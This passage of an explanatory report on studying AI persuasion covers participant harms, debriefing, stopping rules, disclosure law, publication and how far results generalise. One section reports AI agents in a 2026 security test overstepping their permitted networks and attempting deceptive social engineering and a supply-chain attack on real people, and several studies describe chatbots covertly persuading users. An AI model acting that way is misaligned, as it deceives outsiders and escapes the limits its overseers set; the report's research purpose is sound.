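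Distress is harder to predict because the AI's replies are unscripted. Someone who has survived abuse might confide in an AI posing as a trauma counsellor, or recognise their own experience in a story it invents. Researchers can instruct the AI not to adopt such identities, but they need to test whether it follows this instruction. They can also tell participants the general subject in advance, so that people with painful experience of it can decline.

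Participants who become attached to an AI can be harmed when the study ends. *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about romance with AI characters, includes accounts of extreme distress after separation from an AI partner, followed by worsening mental health. These people chose their AI partners, and those who post may be the worst affected, so their accounts don't show how often this would happen in an experiment. But any companionship study that lasts weeks ends by separating participants from the AI. Researchers should tell participants the end date at the start and contact them again afterwards.

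People also reveal personal data in conversations, such as illnesses, political views and family details, and removing their names may not protect them if the details are unusual. Even studying public posts can cause harm. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025) covers a paper that its authors retracted because it had distressed the Reddit community they studied. Researchers should collect only what they need, check whether the AI company keeps the conversations, and set a date for deleting them.

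Minors need extra protection because they can't give full legal consent. For the DoppelBot game, in which AI doubles imitated pupils, Schumacher and colleagues obtained ethics approval, the parents' consent and the pupils' own agreement. The pupils' agreement matters because a child may not want a machine to copy them in front of classmates, even if their parents have consented.

Older adults can be more vulnerable to financial deception. *Bridging the Protection Gap* (2024) attributes this partly to a higher rate of cognitive impairment, and notes that shame makes many reluctant to report fraud. Researchers who wait for complaints may therefore miss the participants they have hurt most, so they should ask every participant directly about harm. They can screen out people with impaired judgement or a recent loss from scams, but excluding everyone over 65 would leave out a group that scammers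 target.

### Does debriefing undo a false belief?

Debriefing usually helps, but telling people that they received false information may not be enough. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them random scores. Even after learning that the scores were random, students with high scores still rated their ability at the task higher than students with low scores did. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained why false impressions tend to survive correction.

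People can therefore keep a belief after its original basis has gone, perhaps because they have thought of their own reasons for it. Later research on misinformation also found that corrections reduce a false claim's influence but often don't remove it. Costello's team got a better result with a conversation that rebutted each false claim about a conspiracy. Belief ended lower than it started, but nobody checked whether this lasted.

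A good debriefing should name the false claims, give the correct facts, and explain what the AI was trying to do and why it may have seemed convincing. Researchers can then ask for another rating to check whether it worked:

remaining effect = mean belief in the persuaded group after debriefing − mean belief in the control group

Suppose belief in a false claim averages 40 points in the control group and 55 in the persuaded group, and debriefing lowers the persuaded group's average to 43. The remaining effect is 3 points. Another rating a few weeks later would show whether the false belief had returned. If it had, participants should get a second correction.

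Researchers can easily overlook participants who leave early, who may have heard the AI's false claims but never see the correction. The correction should therefore go to everyone who started the conversation. Debriefing can also upset people, for example when someone who enjoyed a week of friendly conversation learns that their partner was an AI. Participants should be able to talk to a researcher during the debriefing.

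### Deciding in advance when to stop

A promise to stop if something goes wrong is of little use unless researchers have decided what counts as going wrong. They can set rules such as these before the first session:

- End a conversation if the participant mentions self-harm, appears to be a minor or asks to stop.
- End it if the AI gives dangerous advice, asks for real money or claims an identity that the protocol forbids.
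- Pause the whole study after one serious injury or financial loss, or if more than 2% of participants report lasting distress.
- Resume only after someone outside the research team has reviewed the case.

The 2% is an example, and the right figure depends on the study. Software can flag worrying messages, but a person has to be on duty to read them. Researchers could check all prewritten replies in advance, but not the replies an AI writes during a live conversation.

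### When a test reached people who had not agreed to it

In July 2026, a UK AI Security Institute test of whether AI agents could break into simulated computer networks involved people who weren't participants. The institute's technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), describes 122 attempts at two challenges from 25 to 28 July and 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026) reports that these actions occurred in 10 of the 122 attempts.

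The worst of these actions was an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project, using false identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards to see what they could do, but nobody had told them to deceive anyone. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. Errors in the set-up led some agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, but others took unauthorized action even when they had everything they needed.

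The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began. The institute now plans to monitor tests while they run, which it says would have revealed the behaviour sooner. It has also changed its view of what agents need to be told. Cyber Daily quotes it as saying it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed instructions to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get past security).

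Instructions may not be enough, since some agents had already gone beyond the networks they were told they could attack. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the AI Security Institute published in October, examines why Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, a type of attack that reaches its targets through software they rely on.

A small pilot could easily have missed the problem. If 8% of runs go wrong, as they did here, ten trial runs will all look safe about 43% of the time. Anyone who tests deception with an agent that can send email or post online should therefore use technical controls to stop it from contacting outsiders, since consent forms don't protect people who haven't signed them.

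### What the law requires

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It also bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation with the same result. A low-stakes persuasion experiment should fall outside these bans, but one that risks serious financial or psychological harm might not.

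Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI, unless this is obvious. Concealing an AI partner conflicts with this requirement.

The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service only for scientific research. A chatbot built for one experiment probably qualifies. Using an ordinary commercial chatbot for research does not make it exempt, and it is less clear whether the exemption covers a research chatbot built on a commercial model. A separate exemption covers testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a company that secretly tries a new sales chatbot on its customers can't rely on it.

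In the United States, the rules on disclosure vary by state.

| State | In force since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California (bots) | July 2019 | Don't use a bot that hides what it is to deceive people into a purchase or to influence their vote |
| Utah | May 2024, amended 2025 | Businesses must disclose an AI if a consumer clearly asks, and without being asked in some high-risk professional services |
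| Maine | September 2025 | Businesses must disclose a chatbot that a reasonable consumer could take for a person |
| New York | November 2025 | Companion AIs must identify themselves at the start and every three hours in a long conversation |
| California (companions) | January 2026 | Companion chatbots must identify themselves if a reasonable person could be misled, with extra protection for minors |

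Most of these laws are aimed at businesses, so many university experiments will fall outside them. California's bot law is the easiest for persuasion researchers to break by accident. An experiment in which an AI poses as a person and argues about a real ballot measure could come close to what the law forbids, even if the researchers don't care how anyone votes. Using an invented measure avoids the problem. Online participants may live in any state, so researchers need to know each participant's location before the conversation starts.

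Data protection law also applies. The Zurich team inferred people's ethnicity and political views, which European law treats as especially sensitive. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo she was concerned about possible violations, but she had not opened a formal investigation at the time. Ethics board approval doesn't settle these legal questions.

### Whether to publish

The Zurich moderators asked the university to prevent publication, arguing that researchers who violate a community should not benefit from it and that others would copy them. The university replied that it had no power to do this and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers gave up the benefit of publishing when they decided not to, but copies of their summary are still online and the AI's comments are available for research. The claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive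 as people continues to circulate without the peer review that might have corrected it.

Publishing ethical research raises a different problem when the method is dangerous. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* showed that adding a second model to pick the most persuasive reply can make a small open model nearly as persuasive as a much larger one. Publishing such a result can help governments and platforms recognize that persuasive AI is not limited to a few large companies, but it also gives propagandists a method to copy.

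How much protection secrecy offers depends on what researchers withhold. Withholding the instruction to use facts and evidence would achieve little, because anyone could think of it. Withholding a model trained to pick persuasive replies would protect people more, because rebuilding it would take thousands of conversations with people. Researchers can publish the size of the effect and enough of the method for others to judge it, and share the trained model only with teams that have a good reason to test it. They should publish all their evidence about which warnings and corrections work, because it helps the people whom others are trying to persuade.

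## Judging how far a result applies outside the experiment

People in a persuasion experiment have usually agreed to talk about a set topic in return for money. Outside the experiment, a chatbot has to get people to listen before it can persuade them. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the impact of digital content depends on how many people see it as well as on how persuasive it is. In the simplest case:

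average effect on a population = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

A chatbot campaign can engage only a tiny share of the people who see its adverts. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* describes a test in which adverts on Meta's platforms offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. The adverts reached 8,253 users, and 73 conversations (0.9%) got as far as a second message from the user. If each conversation raised support for a policy by 5 percentage points, as the researchers assumed, average support among everyone who saw the adverts would rise by 0.04 points, or about four more supporters.

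### What changes outside the experiment

Participants pay attention because the experiment requires it. The same researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video advert's effect in a survey experiment would remain if people saw it on YouTube, but did not ask about chatbots. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

The choice of discount can change which method appears cheaper. The researchers estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and adverts $100, but they used the most pessimistic answer, 1%, for the adverts and no discount for the chatbots. With the median answer, the adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbots.

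Letting people refuse a conversation also changes who takes part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most studies give participants no choice about exposure to AI outreach and ignore whether they consider it legitimate. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in politics than most, and their views may be harder to change.

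Participants also tend to hear only one side. In an election campaign, they would hear from opponents, friends and journalists too, and if both sides had equally good chatbots, much of the effect might cancel out. A scam victim who keeps the conversation secret has no one else to challenge what the scammer says.

Repeated contact can strengthen or weaken an AI's influence, since it gives people time to trust the AI and to notice its bias. Immediate effects also may not last. In the month-long companionship trial that Gausen describes, emotional conversations improved people's mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

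Participants lose nothing if they give a mistaken rating, so they have little reason to check what the AI tells them. Someone deciding where to put their savings has more reason to check and more time to do it. An experiment is therefore most likely to overstate an AI's influence on important decisions that people make slowly.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what a company could achieve by secretly instructing its chatbot to take a side. They built a ChatGPT-like platform that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 signed up. Participants spent at least four weeks getting used to the ordinary chatbot, and then software assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

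| Group | People | Chatbot during the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against their view when the topic came up naturally | Unrelated topic |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Argued against their view |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Unrelated topic |

The topic was universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into everyday conversations about jobs and money. The covert instruction let the chatbot mention it at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences. All participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

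The covert persuasion moved opinion, measured with three questions, by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points, about ten times as much.

Velez and colleagues also treated one of the questions, about payments of $1,500 a month, as a vote in a referendum. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. Covert persuasion shifted it by 1 point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true shift may be zero. On the three-question scale, the effect of covert persuasion passed the preregistered one-sided test, but its 95% interval just reaches zero, and none of the seven weekly surveys detected an effect.

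### Why the covert effect was so small

Many participants never encountered the persuasion. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggestions for economic topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, 40% of the covert group still hadn't seen a mention.

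But the rarity of these arguments can't explain the whole gap. The covert instruction raised the share of people who heard an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the instruction's effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07 standard deviations for the people who heard one, only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings also heard 2.4 times as many arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their views didn't change any more.

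A passing mention is probably just a weak argument. The sentences about basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation that included any, compared with 212 in the open one. The models could be more persuasive than this, since in a test before the study, a single open conversation moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

A chatbot can also persuade people when its aim is hidden. In a pilot, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health. It moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced chatbot. But here the researchers had made sure that the conversation was about social media.

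The timing of the survey also favoured the open conversation. Participants rated the policy straight after it, whereas a covert argument could be weeks old by then. The team cancelled a later survey because the covert effect was so small, and nobody knows how much of the open effect lasted. If it had faded as GPT-4o's effect did in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 0.13 to 0.15 would have remained after a month, roughly four times the covert effect instead of ten.

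Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracy. Their conclusion is reasonable when the risk comes from a company quietly nudging users on one issue. The company would have to push harder to get a larger effect, and users would be more likely to notice. Even the mild nudging in the study made people rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as before.

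The study is weaker evidence about what a more determined company could achieve by training a model to persuade or slant its answers on many subjects at once. Participants also knew they might encounter persuasive information, which users of a commercial chatbot may not expect. A shift of 1 point, if real, could decide a close election.

### The dispute over real-world influence

Tadepalli argues that AI's persuasive power in experiments has not carried over to politics. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations reached a real audience, and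 that many such operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade people who are listening. Simon thinks it is harder to get people's attention and to shift views they already hold, and that these difficulties will limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future.

Some of Tadepalli's evidence has little to do with conversation. AI-generated videos are adverts, and Republicans might have done even worse without theirs. The 1.7% reply rate to the chatbot is low, but it doesn't measure whether the chatbot persuaded the people who replied. It would be more useful if compared with the reply rate for texts from human volunteers. OpenAI's first report also dates from 2024, and it could only cover operations that the company had caught.

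Election results are also too crude to reveal a modest effect. If a campaign holds conversations with 5% of voters and one in ten of those conversations wins a vote, its share of the vote rises by 0.5 points. Nobody could detect that increase in the result when polls miss by four points for other reasons.

Experiments during real election campaigns provide better evidence. Before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland, researchers randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. In the US, conversations of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the effects were weaker but still present a month later, and that the chatbots seldom changed how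 people planned to vote. Vargiu and Nai warn in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that the chatbots' facts were not always accurate, especially when they supported right-wing positions.

These voters faced a real choice and were hearing other campaign messages, so two common objections to persuasion experiments don't apply here. But the researchers arranged the conversations, so the results don't show how many voters a chatbot could reach on its own.

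Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the experiments, and places current AI's persuasiveness somewhere between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. Linch also argues that experiments may understate how persuasive AI can be, because ethics rules stop researchers from letting it lie as freely as the Zurich team's Reddit accounts did.

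The evidence favours Tadepalli and Simon's view that reach is the main limit on mass political persuasion. It is less reassuring about people who already talk to a chatbot every day or whom a scammer has targeted. Reach could also grow. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and politics, policy or social issues in almost 6%. Even these small shares amount to many conversations, because the total is very large.

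### How long effects last

The persuasive effects of a conversation usually fade but don't always disappear.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues' social media pilot | 3 weeks | 58% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (GPT-4o) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* | 5 weeks | 57% |
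| Velez and colleagues' social media pilot | 9 weeks | 16% (not significant) |
| AI in the comparison with expert persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 15% |

These percentages depend partly on which outcome is measured. In the five-week study, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained on a scale averaging three immigration questions. Its effect on the share of people who supported one of those policies, lower college fees for immigrants without legal status, fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so 38% remained. The effect of a video of a teacher arguing for the same policy lasted about as well as the chatbot's (56% remained on the three-question scale), which suggests that persuasion by AI doesn't fade unusually fast.

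Some effects may last for weeks or months. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those views had no detectable effect.

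How long an effect needs to last depends on the decision. A campaign that reaches people two days before they vote doesn't need its effect to last a month, but a health service that wants people to give up smoking needs an effect that lasts for years.

### Other countries and other people

Most of the large persuasion experiments recruited people in the UK or the US. This is a problem because in Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. The voter experiments also covered Canada and Poland, but applying a result from one country to most others is still a guess. Before relying on a result in another country, researchers should run at least a small version of the experiment there in the local language, which the model may handle less well.

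A sample can also be unusual within its own country. Velez and colleagues invited voters by email, and fewer than one in a thousand signed up. Of the people they assigned to groups, 52% were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of all registered voters in the three states, and 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72%. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair, but people who volunteer to chat with an AI for months may respond to it differently from those who ignored the email.

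### How results age

A result from older models may not hold for newer ones. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, from May 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were no more persuasive than campaign videos. Later that year, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reported similar experiments with 19,145 people. On college fees for immigrants, four newer models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

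The later chatbots may have been more persuasive partly because their instructions changed, not only because the models were better. The earlier chatbots were told to listen and build rapport, as door-to-door canvassers do, and typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. The later ones were told simply to persuade, or to persuade with information, and typically wrote 614 words. Longer and more informative messages seem to help AI persuade.

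Advice about how to persuade can also become outdated. An instruction to use facts and evidence was the most effective strategy in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, but in the later experiments, a similar instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

Studies can reach different results even when they use the same model. Argyle et al. (2025) found no evidence that talking with an AI was much more persuasive than reading a single generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found a clear advantage for conversation. Both studies used GPT-4o, so a stronger model is not the obvious explanation. The second study's much larger sample may have helped to reveal the difference.

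An old experiment that produced a null result is worth rerunning if a better model could plausibly change that result. If the original confidence interval was wide, the rerun also needs a larger sample. A low reply rate to text messages depends more on people's habits than on the model, so it is worth measuring again when those habits change.

The best rerun tests the old model, if it is still available, alongside the new one with the same instructions. If the old model performs as it did before and the new one does better, the improvement probably comes from the new model. If the old model's results have changed too, people or the procedure have changed.

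A positive result can also stop holding over time. A company may train its next model to refuse the task, as GPT-5.2 mostly did when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories, or people may become warier of chatbots.

### How developers and regulators use the evidence

AI companies use evidence about persuasion to decide which models need extra safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the capabilities that would trigger them. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company's manipulation experiments test whether beliefs and behaviour change, but not how many people a real campaign would reach or how badly it would harm them.

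OpenAI originally included persuasion in its Preparedness Framework and rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion in 2024. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* criticises that rating because it relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the messages were, which is rarely related to how much the messages change minds. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks and said it would deal with it through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

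The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that companies signing its safety chapter agree to assess. This risk includes attempts to influence both large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. The two require different evidence, because limited reach makes it harder to sway an electorate, but someone targeting a minister or a bank manager may need only one conversation.

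These documents can change, so anyone relying on a threshold should check the latest version. Velez and colleagues recommend that future assessments measure how often persuasive content reaches users in ordinary use. Companies can measure this from their own records. Outsiders can regularly send a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers start to favour one side.

### Checking a published claim

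*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines that funders, journals and policymakers can use to review a trial. Readers with less time can start with seven questions. The table applies these questions to a claim in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, the June 2026 version of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert persuaders. The paper claims that AI out-persuades experts and that this has "significant implications for political communication".

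| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who took part? | Members of an online panel who had agreed to a typed conversation |
| How did the AI reach them? | Software connected them |
| What was the AI compared with? | Debaters, canvassers and others typing in a chat window, not speaking |
| What did the researchers measure? | Opinion ratings, and donations from a £1 bonus |
| How precise is the result? | The lead over experts is clear, but the size of the donation ratio is not |
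| How long did it last? | Most of the change in opinion had gone after five to ten months |
| How old are the models? | Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and stronger models have followed |

The evidence supports the claim that AI out-persuades experts, but only for typed conversations with people who have agreed to take part. The implications for political communication are less certain because the experiments didn't test how many people such conversations would reach. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation (2026)* makes the general point that researchers can use random assignment to show what caused a measured change, but not whether the measure captures the claimed benefit.

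The donation figure needs the most caution. The June version describes the AI as nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers, but the canvassers' effect was too uncertain to give a reliable ratio. Linch adds that gifts of a few pence may not predict how people give their own money. A charity could reasonably take the result as a reason to try an AI in its website chat, but not as a reason to budget for three times the donations.
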